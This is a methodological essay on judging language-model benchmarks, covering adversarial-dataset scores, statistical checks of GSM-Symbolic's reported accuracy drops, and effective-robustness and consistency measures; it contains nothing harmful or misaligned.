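The margin is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above average within their own group. The bonus, between 0 and 1, is higher for questions that better separate strong from weak participants. When the discrimination parameter is positive, the bonus equals 1 − exp(−discrimination). Expert disagreement measures how much the estimated chance of success varies among the most skilled people.

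If skilled people have a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models have a 60% chance, the margin is 0.30. A discrimination of 1.6 gives a bonus of 0.80. With a disagreement of 0.10, the score is 0.30 × 1.80 / 1.10, or about 0.49. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

The disagreement term is meant to penalise ambiguous questions, but it may also penalise good ones. It uses each expert's chance of success from the fitted curve, and two experts of different skill can have quite different chances on a clear, difficult question. Reading the experts' answers would help distinguish differences in skill from ambiguity.

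Sung and colleagues report using 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models. (They also report 10,391 responses for just one of their datasets, so the total is unclear.) They compared four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Their own questions, from a writing competition | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to check | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General-knowledge questions, often in two steps | −0.21 |

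TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply as newer models were added. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onwards. These changes show that a dataset is adversarial only relative to particular models. The figures stop at 2024, so they do not show whether AdvQA is still hard for current models.

The comparison between datasets is less certain than the changes over time because the datasets were tested on different groups of people. The people who answered AdvQA included teams of trivia experts, while crowd workers answered Bamboogle, which may explain some of the difference in margin. AdvScore is also hard to apply to specialist benchmarks such as *FrontierScience*, where most people would fail and a suitable human sample might consist of a few researchers.

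### What to report

A tester should name each target model and its version, describe the prompt and tools, and state how many attempts the model had. The results table should list target models and their close relatives separately, because choosing questions the targets got wrong lowers these models' scores most.

The tester should report the rejection rate, which is the share of candidate items that screening removed, separately for items that were too easy and items that were faulty. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural understanding, gives the first figure clearly. Its builders ran four models on 2,200 candidates and sent the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly to manual review. The paper warns that the 147 items all four models missed may be invalid. For questions written by people, the tester should also report the number of attempts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti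 and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the screening models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers later reduced these to a final set of 2,500.

Publishing the easy items as well is better still. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) contains 133 questions about financial documents, selected from 246 by removing those that two AI agents both answered correctly. The other 113 remain available in a fuller version. A model that solved half of the 133 and 95% of the 113 would score 71% on the full set, a much fairer measure of its ability than 50%.

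The tester should measure human accuracy using people who have not seen the answers, and should state their expertise. Testing the same people on some of the rejected items shows whether the selected items are harder for humans too. For specialist questions, the tester can ask a second expert to solve each item independently and report how often the two experts agree.

The results should also cover models from other developers that were not used to select the questions. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) includes 38 questions about trading software that passed a filter meant to keep questions a model must run code to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each answered 23 of them without running code, and the paper concludes that the questions' difficulty depends on the model used for filtering.

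Finally, the tester should run every model on a random sample of the original candidates, after removing faulty items in the same way. If A and B both score 80% on the random sample, but A scores 0% and B scores 50% on the selected items, the selection caused the difference.

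## Checking a reported drop: the case of GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic is a rewritten version of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The 2024 paper that introduced it reported that models lose accuracy when the names and numbers in a problem change, and lose far more when an irrelevant clause is added. Other researchers have since re-examined both results, asking whether chance could have produced the drops, whether the variants were as easy as the original problems, and whether the recorded answers were still the only defensible ones.

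### From 100 problems to 5,000

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turns 100 problems from GSM8K's test set into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables that have permitted ranges. Conditions keep the resulting problems sensible, for instance by requiring a whole-number answer. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The solver has to find the number of balls, which is 14. A program can substitute other numbers and calculate the new answer in the same way.

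The researchers generated 50 variants from each of 100 templates and arranged the 5,000 problems into 50 sets, each with one variant per template. They read ten variants per template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. The variants keep the solution method but change the answer, like the simple variants in MATH-Perturb, so a model can fail on them just by making an arithmetic error.

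Of three further versions, one removes a clause from each problem, one adds a clause, and one adds two. In one template, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. The answer is $31. Without the price change, the call costs $36. If the rate instead falls a second time, to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces that to $18.

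The last version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

### The 2024 results

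Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The table gives five of them.

| Accuracy (%) | 100 originals | One clause fewer | GSM-Symbolic | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 11.0 | 24.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
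| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores differed by about 15 points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The much-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's result on the version with an irrelevant clause, measured in percentage points from its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set.

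The paper took these results as signs that the models match patterns from their training data, and hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning. It also suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores on GSM-Symbolic.

### Could chance produce the drop?

Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% rests on 100 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of such a score:

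standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

The standard error here is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.2 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points in either direction, which is as large as the model's 5.9-point drop.

The average over the variants looks far more precise because it rests on 5,000 answers. If these were independent, the margin at 82.1% would be 1.1 points. But a model that has trouble with one variant of a template will probably have trouble with many of the other 49. If every variant of a template gave the same result, the 5,000 answers would hold no more information about the model's general ability than 100 would, and the margin would be 7.5 points. A clustered standard error estimates where a benchmark lies between these extremes. Miller found that the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which translates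 the same problems into many languages, and three times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's scores on the original and variant questions. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model's true accuracy were the same on both versions. At the usual 5% level, only four of the 25 models had significantly different scores. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 25 tests.

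Two of the four may also be clerical errors, made by copying one model's row into another's. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, yet the results table lists both at 25.6% on the variants, with the same standard deviation. Llama3-8b and its tuned version likewise share a score of 74.6%. When other researchers later reran Gemma-7b, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

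The post then tested for a general decline with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises. Scores of related models tend to rise and fall together, so each test covered only seven models, one from each family. The p-value was 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest. This is weak evidence that the 2024 models did somewhat worse on the variants.

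### What pairing adds

Fisher's test treats the originals and the variants as unrelated questions, which makes real drops harder to detect. Each variant has a base item, so a tester with the result for each question can count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. Suppose a model solves 88 of 100 base items and 82 of their variants. An unpaired comparison gives the 6-point drop a margin of error of 9.9 points. If the model lost six items and gained none, the paired margin is 4.7 points, and the drop exceeds it. If the model lost 12 and gained six, the paired margin is 8.2 points, and the drop falls within it. The post could not make this calculation because Mirzadeh and colleagues had published only totals.

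The table in GSM-Symbolic does allow a rough alternative test. If the original problems were no easier than their variants, the 100 originals would behave like a 51st set from the same templates. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 sets have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its score on the originals is 1.7 standard deviations above their average. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Phi-3-medium's 6.5-point drop is 2.3 standard deviations, a gap that chance would match or exceed about 2% of the time. By this estimate, chance is an unlikely explanation for more of the drops than Fisher's test suggests.

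Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test, in which they treated the score on the originals as exact and checked whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it. Almost any gap is significant under this test, because the average of 50 sets varies very little. In a later version of their paper, they concede that the results are not significant under the post's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understands a question should solve every version with new names, so they see no reason to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss.

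Gemma2-9b, their example, is inconsistent in this sense. But so is a model that makes random errors on 10% of all questions, even though it is equally accurate on originals and variants.

### Why the spread grows as accuracy falls

Scores varied more from set to set on the versions with more clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that matching patterns becomes much harder on longer problems. A post in ICLR Blogposts offers a simpler explanation. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers has variance N × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. For 100 questions, the standard deviation is about 2 points at 95% accuracy, 4 points at 80% and 5 points at 50%. A model's scores will therefore vary more as its accuracy falls from 95% towards 50%, whatever caused the fall.

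The two explanations predict opposite changes in standard deviation for a model whose accuracy starts below 50%. Gemma-2b's accuracy fell from 24.5% on the shortest problems to 1.5% on the longest, and its standard deviation shrank from 3.9 points to 1.6, as the formula predicts.

The formula correctly predicts that the spread increases, but not always by how much. For Phi-3.5-mini it predicts standard deviations of 3.8, 4.8 and 5.0 points on GSM-Symbolic and the two longer versions. The measured values are 3.4, 5.4 and 6.3. Mixing easy and hard templates lowers the spread below the formula's prediction, which explains the first value but not the other two. The spread would be larger if the sets had fewer than 100 questions, or if a model's errors within a set tended to occur together. Calling the whole increase a statistical artefact, as the post nearly does, goes a little too far.

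### Were the new numbers harder?

A drop too large to be chance can still come from harder items. The toy-counting template printed in the paper allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it could never produce the original problem, which has 62 toys in total and 14 bouncy balls. The post measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths and used this to estimate how often they would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the printed ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

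Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the range of numbers did not grow much and that the models they tested could handle it. They extracted the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote while solving problems and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Because errors compound, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points on problems with four calculations. The model's reported drop was 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors probably explain some of the drop but not most of it.

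Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the result for every question. Across all the templates, the numbers were larger overall in the variants than in the originals. The share of numbers at or below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

They used a mixed model, a regression that allows for repeated versions of the same question. In the usual notation it is

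Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a rewritten problem, and "Id" identifies the template. Written out, the formula is

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × Variant + u

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number a sets the model's general level, and u adjusts for each template's difficulty, with positive values for easy templates and negative values for hard ones. The term b is the effect of rewriting after this adjustment. Including u also keeps the analysis from treating 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

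Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that rewriting halves the odds of success, so an 80% chance of success on a template (odds of 4 to 1) falls to 67% (2 to 1). To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model on 2,000 random selections of templates, keeping all versions of a template together.

Eight of the 20 language models scored significantly lower on the variants, and none scored significantly higher. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's 20-point drop remained significant. Still, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, which would be very unlikely if each had been as likely to rise as to fall. These are not 19 independent results, because the models are related and all answered the same 100 originals. But they do suggest that the originals were slightly easier for these models as a group, whether because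 the models had seen them in training or because the originals have smaller numbers.

To separate those explanations, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1 | Id)

Here γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the problem (the fit uses its distance from the average). The original toy problem has γ = log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62, or about 5.1. A variant with 60 blocks, 40 animals, 50 rings and a total of 300 has about 7.6. With γ in the formula, "Variant" measures the effect of rewriting when number size is held constant. That effect remained significant for only four of the eight models: Phi-2, Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B.

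An effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size accounted for about half of the effect on the log-odds scale. Gemma-2b's barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.49, so larger numbers are a poor explanation for its drop. It lost significance mainly because the estimate became less certain. The measure γ is also rough, since it ignores decimals, fractions, numbers written as words and the operations a problem needs.

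### Rerunning the same test

Długosz and colleagues found another source of error when they tried to repeat the original procedure. Some drops differed from the published ones by more than 20 points. The largest differences were in the suspicious rows for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, but there were others. For example, Gemma-2-9b scored 69% on the original questions, where Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported 87%. Different model versions or small differences in the prompt may be responsible. The average drop was about the same in both studies, so the general tendency is more trustworthy than any one model's drop.

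Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight affected models four new prompts. Two reworded the worked examples, and two asked for a short Python program so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five models, the change was not significant with any of the four prompts. Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 0.2 with reworded examples, but this was because its score fell from 87% to 73% on the originals and from 79% to 73% on the variants.

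Phi-2's drop was still 8 and 17 points with the reworded examples but disappeared when the model wrote programs, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. The drops were likely to shrink somewhat on retesting anyway, because the researchers retested only models whose first drop had been significant, which favours drops enlarged by chance.

### The baseline in newer tests

The drop from new names and numbers is small in more recent models. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of 0.8 to 2.2 points on GSM-Symbolic for GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Paraphrasing GSM8K changed the same models' scores by −1.2 to +1.0 points, so new numbers may account for little of the drop.

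Their own rewrites change a problem's story but keep the numbers and the answer, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 7 points on rewritten GSM8K items. The abstract's figure is much larger, an average relative drop of about 28%, but it comes from the strictest setting of a filter, which removed every variant that three other models had consistently solved. The base items were not filtered this way, so part of the 28% is due to adversarial selection.

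Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K problems with new numbers. They started from the 1,885 of 2,000 problems that the model GPT-OSS had solved, produced 732 variants that passed their checks, and measured every model's drop from 100%. Gemma4 solved 74.2% of the variants, which they report as a drop of 25.8 points. But Gemma4 had solved only 81.4% of the original 2,000 problems, so it could have solved at most 86% of the 1,885. If the problems behind the 732 variants are typical of the 1,885, Gemma4's drop is at most about 12 points.

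The 100% baseline is too high even for GPT-OSS, whose reported drop is 12.2 points, because the model might not solve all 1,885 original problems on a second run.

### Was the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

Neither chance nor number size explains the results on GSM-NoOp. All 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the originals, according to ICLR Blogposts, and the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.016 is the lowest possible with seven models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also used other GSM-NoOp problems as the worked examples, to show that the extra clause should be ignored. This did not help either of the two models they report.

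A sensible reader might not always ignore the added clause. In the kiwi problem it is clearly irrelevant, since small kiwis still count toward the total. In another published example, the question is how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but a reader might reasonably leave out the donated items and answer $39, as o1-preview and o1-mini did.

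Earlier test builders had worried that an added sentence could change a problem's answer. *GSM-Symbolic*'s best-known predecessor, described in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), used hand-written sentences, many of them about unrelated details such as a person's shoe size. The writers took special care with things that people share, such as money within a family, because a sentence about one person's money could affect the answer for another.

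In March 2026, other researchers repeated the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Opus write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the published examples as a guide. On the 945 usable problems this produced, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. They then had GPT-5.5 classify each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 clauses (12%) as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

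The difference must come from which problems the researchers kept. Better models cannot explain it, because GPT-4o was the same version that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested, and it again lost accuracy on the unfiltered problems. Ambiguity is a plausible reason, but the experiment has three weaknesses.

The clauses were new. The similar drop before filtering suggests that they resembled Apple's, but nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous.

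Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, but it often disagreed with the other judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop disappeared with either judge's selection, so the result is less dependent on one model's judgment. It is still unclear how many clauses people would find ambiguous.

The filter may also have kept the easy cases. It removed a clause about last month's sale price, although that price doesn't affect what a customer pays today. The test was meant to measure whether models can ignore this kind of irrelevant but usable-looking number. If a judge model labels a clause ambiguous whenever it looks relevant, the filter removes the items that models get wrong, which is the reverse of adversarial selection and guarantees a small measured drop. The sample is also only 117 questions,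 which at 95% accuracy leaves a margin of about 4 points, enough to hide a modest drop but not one of 30 points.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) provides evidence that irrelevant information can hurt models even when it is not part of the calculation. It builds each problem from a graph that records which quantities depend on which, so distractors can be kept out of the calculation by design. Models' accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose, and the effect was stronger in problems with more reasoning steps. It is still unknown how much of the 2024 drop came from this kind of distraction. Giving the original problems to people who have not seen the answers would test this directly. If they also subtract the donated loaves, that problem is faulty, and if they count all 190 kiwis, the models made a mistake.

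### Which of the 2024 claims survive

Scores vary between sets of variants, which is a good reason not to trust a single score on 100 questions. But chance would produce most of this variation, so it is poor evidence about reasoning.

After these checks, the models of 2024 still tended to score slightly lower on new names and numbers, but Phi-2 is the only model whose drop held up under every statistical check. Contamination may have contributed, but the new questions also contain larger numbers, so this isn't certain. It is also credible that models are more sensitive to changes in numbers than in names, though only changes in numbers require new arithmetic.

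Extra clauses clearly lowered the accuracy of the weaker models by making the problems harder, but o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as with none. Accuracy did fall sharply on the GSM-NoOp items, but without an audit of those items, the drop cannot show that the models failed to understand the problems.

The evidence does not support the claim that language models cannot reason, and the claim would not have followed even if every drop had been real. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of problems whose combinations of numbers it had most likely never seen, and memorised answers cannot explain that score.

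### A checklist for a reported drop

1. Find the number of base items, not just the number of variants. If 12% of answers change between an original and its variant, a test with one variant per item needs about 1,000 base items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. With 100 items, it can reliably detect only a drop of about 10 points.
2. Compare each variant with its own base item, and publish the result for every question so that others can do the same.
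3. Keep all versions of a question together when calculating uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.
4. Run the originals twice with the same model and measure the "drop" between the two runs. Any drop from rewriting has to be larger than this.
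5. Count how many models and versions the researchers tested, and correct for it. *evalci* (2026), a software library, handles paired results, repeated answers and multiple tests.
6. Measure each model's baseline on the same items that produced the variants. Don't assume 100%, and don't filter the variants by difficulty unless the base items go through the same filter.
7. Compare the size of the numbers, the length of the text and the number of steps in the two versions. If they differ, add them to the analysis and report how far the estimated effect moves, as well as whether it is still significant.
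8. Have people solve a sample of the variants without seeing the recorded answers. Two people should judge each doubtful item independently, before they know which items the models failed.
9. Look for identical rows and other copying errors in the results table, then rerun at least one model with a fixed version and a published prompt.

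## Separating robustness from general ability

Even after testers rule out chance, item difficulty and faulty answer keys as explanations for a drop in accuracy, the drop can add little to what they already knew from ordinary accuracy. More capable models do better on almost any benchmark, including rewritten and adversarial ones. If a new model scores 70% on a set of altered questions and its predecessor scored 60%, the new model may be more robust, or it may just be better at the task.

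In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely robustness benchmarks follow general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score per model, then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each robustness benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.82 for *Adversarial NLI*, about the same as the correlation between mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams. It was 0.66 for AdvGLUE and 0.62 for the unedited questions behind AdvGLUE, so adding the attacks did not make the ranking depend less on general ability. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, the correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

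A high correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only ability, because stronger models may also be more robust. Some correlation is inevitable, since accuracy on edited questions depends partly on being able to answer the original ones. It is more useful to compare a model's accuracy on edited questions with the accuracy that its ordinary score predicts.

### Effective robustness

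Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed this comparison for image classifiers. They gave the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% when the pictures change and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% classifier is still slightly ahead on the new pictures, but it lost 14 points and the other lost only five. Their measure, effective robustness, compares each model with what is normal for its ordinary accuracy:

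effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

To make the prediction, a tester runs many ordinary models on both test sets and converts each accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). Accuracy itself cannot follow a straight line for long, because it has to stay between 0 and 100%, but log-odds have no such limits. The tester then fits

log-odds on changed data = w × log-odds on ordinary data + b

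and converts the prediction back to a percentage. Suppose w is 1 and b is −0.6. The line then predicts 68.7% for the 80% classifier and 83.2% for the 90% one. Their effective robustness is 6.3 and −7.2 points.

Taori and colleagues fitted such lines to 78 standard classifiers and used them to judge most of the other 126 in their collection. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, the line fitted almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models close to it. Training on much larger and more varied data raised only some models above the line, by one or two points.

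*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and several other kinds of data. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples usually moved it along the line but not off it. One exception was tumour detection in tissue samples. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital, so ordinary accuracy was almost useless as a predictor. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the changed data. A tester therefore has to check how well the line fits before using it.

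Effective robustness can rise even when a model gets worse. Classifiers trained to resist tiny changes to pixels were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of neighbouring video frames, but that training had lowered their accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a robustness technique improve both a model's position relative to the line and its accuracy on the changed data. A score of zero means that a model is typical for its accuracy, but a typical model may still lose a lot of accuracy on the changed data. Effective robustness doesn't reveal a weakness that every model shares, because the models would all lie on the line.

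### Fitting the line to a rewritten benchmark

On a rewritten benchmark, accuracy on the base items replaces ordinary accuracy, and accuracy on the variants replaces accuracy on changed data. The tester needs a range of weak and strong comparison models, and should fit the line without the model under test so that it doesn't pull the line towards itself. Every model has to answer the same items and variants under the same conditions, so collecting results from separate papers is unlikely to work. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for generating standard text changes, points out that researchers each write their own versions of common edits, so their robustness figures are not directly comparable.

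Base accuracy also has to be comparable across models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a source it wasn't trained on, so the line predicts too low a score for it on the changed data, and its actual score looks impressive. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted from accuracy on both test sets at once. In a similar comparison on small photographs, this cut the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

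In language models, contamination causes the opposite error. A model that has memorised some base items has an inflated base score, so the line predicts too high a score on the harder or rewritten items, and the model looks more fragile than it is. Scores on new items matched to the base items, as GSM1k is to GSM8K, could serve as a second predictor.

When a test set is selected adversarially, accuracy on it may not rise linearly with accuracy on the standard test. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit a separate line to each group.

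Huang and colleagues' results for 18 models allow a rough trial on MATH-Perturb, whose hard variants look like the original problems but need a different method. A line relating the log-odds of accuracy on the hard variants to those on the originals has a slope of 0.94 and an R² of 0.96. Accuracy on the originals predicts most of the variation in accuracy on the hard variants, although the fit is closer partly because the models range from 13% to 94%. The line predicts 81.9% for o1-mini, which scored 78.5%, and 38.8% for GPT-4o, which scored 39.4%. With 279 problems, either difference could be due to chance.

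Five of the six small models specialised in mathematics fall below the line. Extra training on MATH's public problems could explain this, because it would raise their scores on the originals more than on the variants. But the five models are only 1.5 to 4 points below the line, which is too little to show this effect in any one of them.

### Points, percentages and log-odds

Fitting the line takes many models, so a tester with only two or three usually reports the drop in score instead. The scale used to measure the drop can reverse the ranking. The table shows four models on MATH-Perturb.

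| | Original → hard variant | Points lost | Relative drop | Log-odds lost | Distance from the line, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% → 78.5% | 15.8 | 17% | 1.51 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% → 39.4% | 27.6 | 41% | 1.14 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% → 10.0% | 26.5 | 73% | 1.64 | −6.1 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12.9% → 7.5% | 5.4 | 42% | 0.60 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o is less robust than o1-mini when measured by points lost or relative drop, but more robust when measured by log-odds. MAmmoTH2-8B loses the fewest points of all 18 models, mainly because its original score was so low.

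Each scale treats a different kind of loss as equal for all models. Suppose a rewrite adds a step that every model gets right 80% of the time. A model at 90% falls to 72% and one at 50% falls to 40%, so both lose a fifth of their score, but the first loses 18 points and the second loses 10. If the items are instead equally hard at first and the rewrite makes each one harder by one unit on the scale of item response theory, the 90% model falls to 77% and the 50% model to 27%, which is the same loss in log-odds. Models would lose the same number of points if, for instance, ten variants had wrong answer keys and every model had solved the base items.

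The same difficulty arises in psychology. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a paper on why people find repeated statements more believable, explains that the effects of two influences can add up on one scale but appear to interact on another. Before seeing the results, a tester should therefore decide what a rewrite would do to a model with no special weakness, and choose the scale that fits that expectation.

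Log-odds are also sensitive to a few answers when accuracy is near 100%. Of the 279 original problems, o1-mini got only 16 wrong. If it had got 23 wrong, its loss in log-odds would have been 1.12, slightly smaller than GPT-4o's. The reversal in the table could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 12-percentage-point difference between the two models' drops in accuracy is too large for that. At exactly 100%, log-odds are infinite, so the tester has to use an adjustment, such as adding 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones.

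### What consistency adds

All these scores compare averages, in which gains and losses on different items cancel out. Consistency, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to every version, reveals these changes, but it also counts items where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running an AI agent five times on the same task and scoring it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. They intend the measure to be independent of accuracy, but an improvement in ability can lower it. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 60. Its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 1. Now suppose a new agent, which most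 users would prefer, solves the same 40 tasks every time and each of the others half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, but its consistency is only about 0.4.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on paraphrases divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, which discards improvements. If rewording changes accuracy from 50% to 55% on one benchmark and from 50% to 45% on another, the ratios are 1 and 0.9. They average 0.95, although the average change in accuracy is zero. Even random variation therefore makes a model look less robust.

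Romanou and colleagues instead divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

total variance of Y = variance between items + average variance within items

A model's results vary between items because some questions are consistently easier than others, and within items because the model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. The brittleness score is the within-item share of the total variance. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Because each version was run only once, the score also includes variation that would have occurred without any edits.

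This share depends on ability too. If a model always solves 90 of 100 items and solves the other ten half the time, its within-item variance is 0.025 out of a total of 0.0475, so its brittleness score is 53%. If another model always solves 50, always fails 30 and solves 20 half the time, its within-item variance is 0.05 out of a total of 0.24, so its score is 21%. The weaker model is unstable on twice as many items but gets a lower brittleness score because it also has many stable failures. Reporting the within-item variance next to the share would show that the weaker model is less stable.

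### Does robustness come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task as they master it. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They ran each item in 24 ways, combining two prompt wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They counted a model as consistent on an item only if all 24 answers matched.

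Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, all the models had accuracies between 95% and 97%, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

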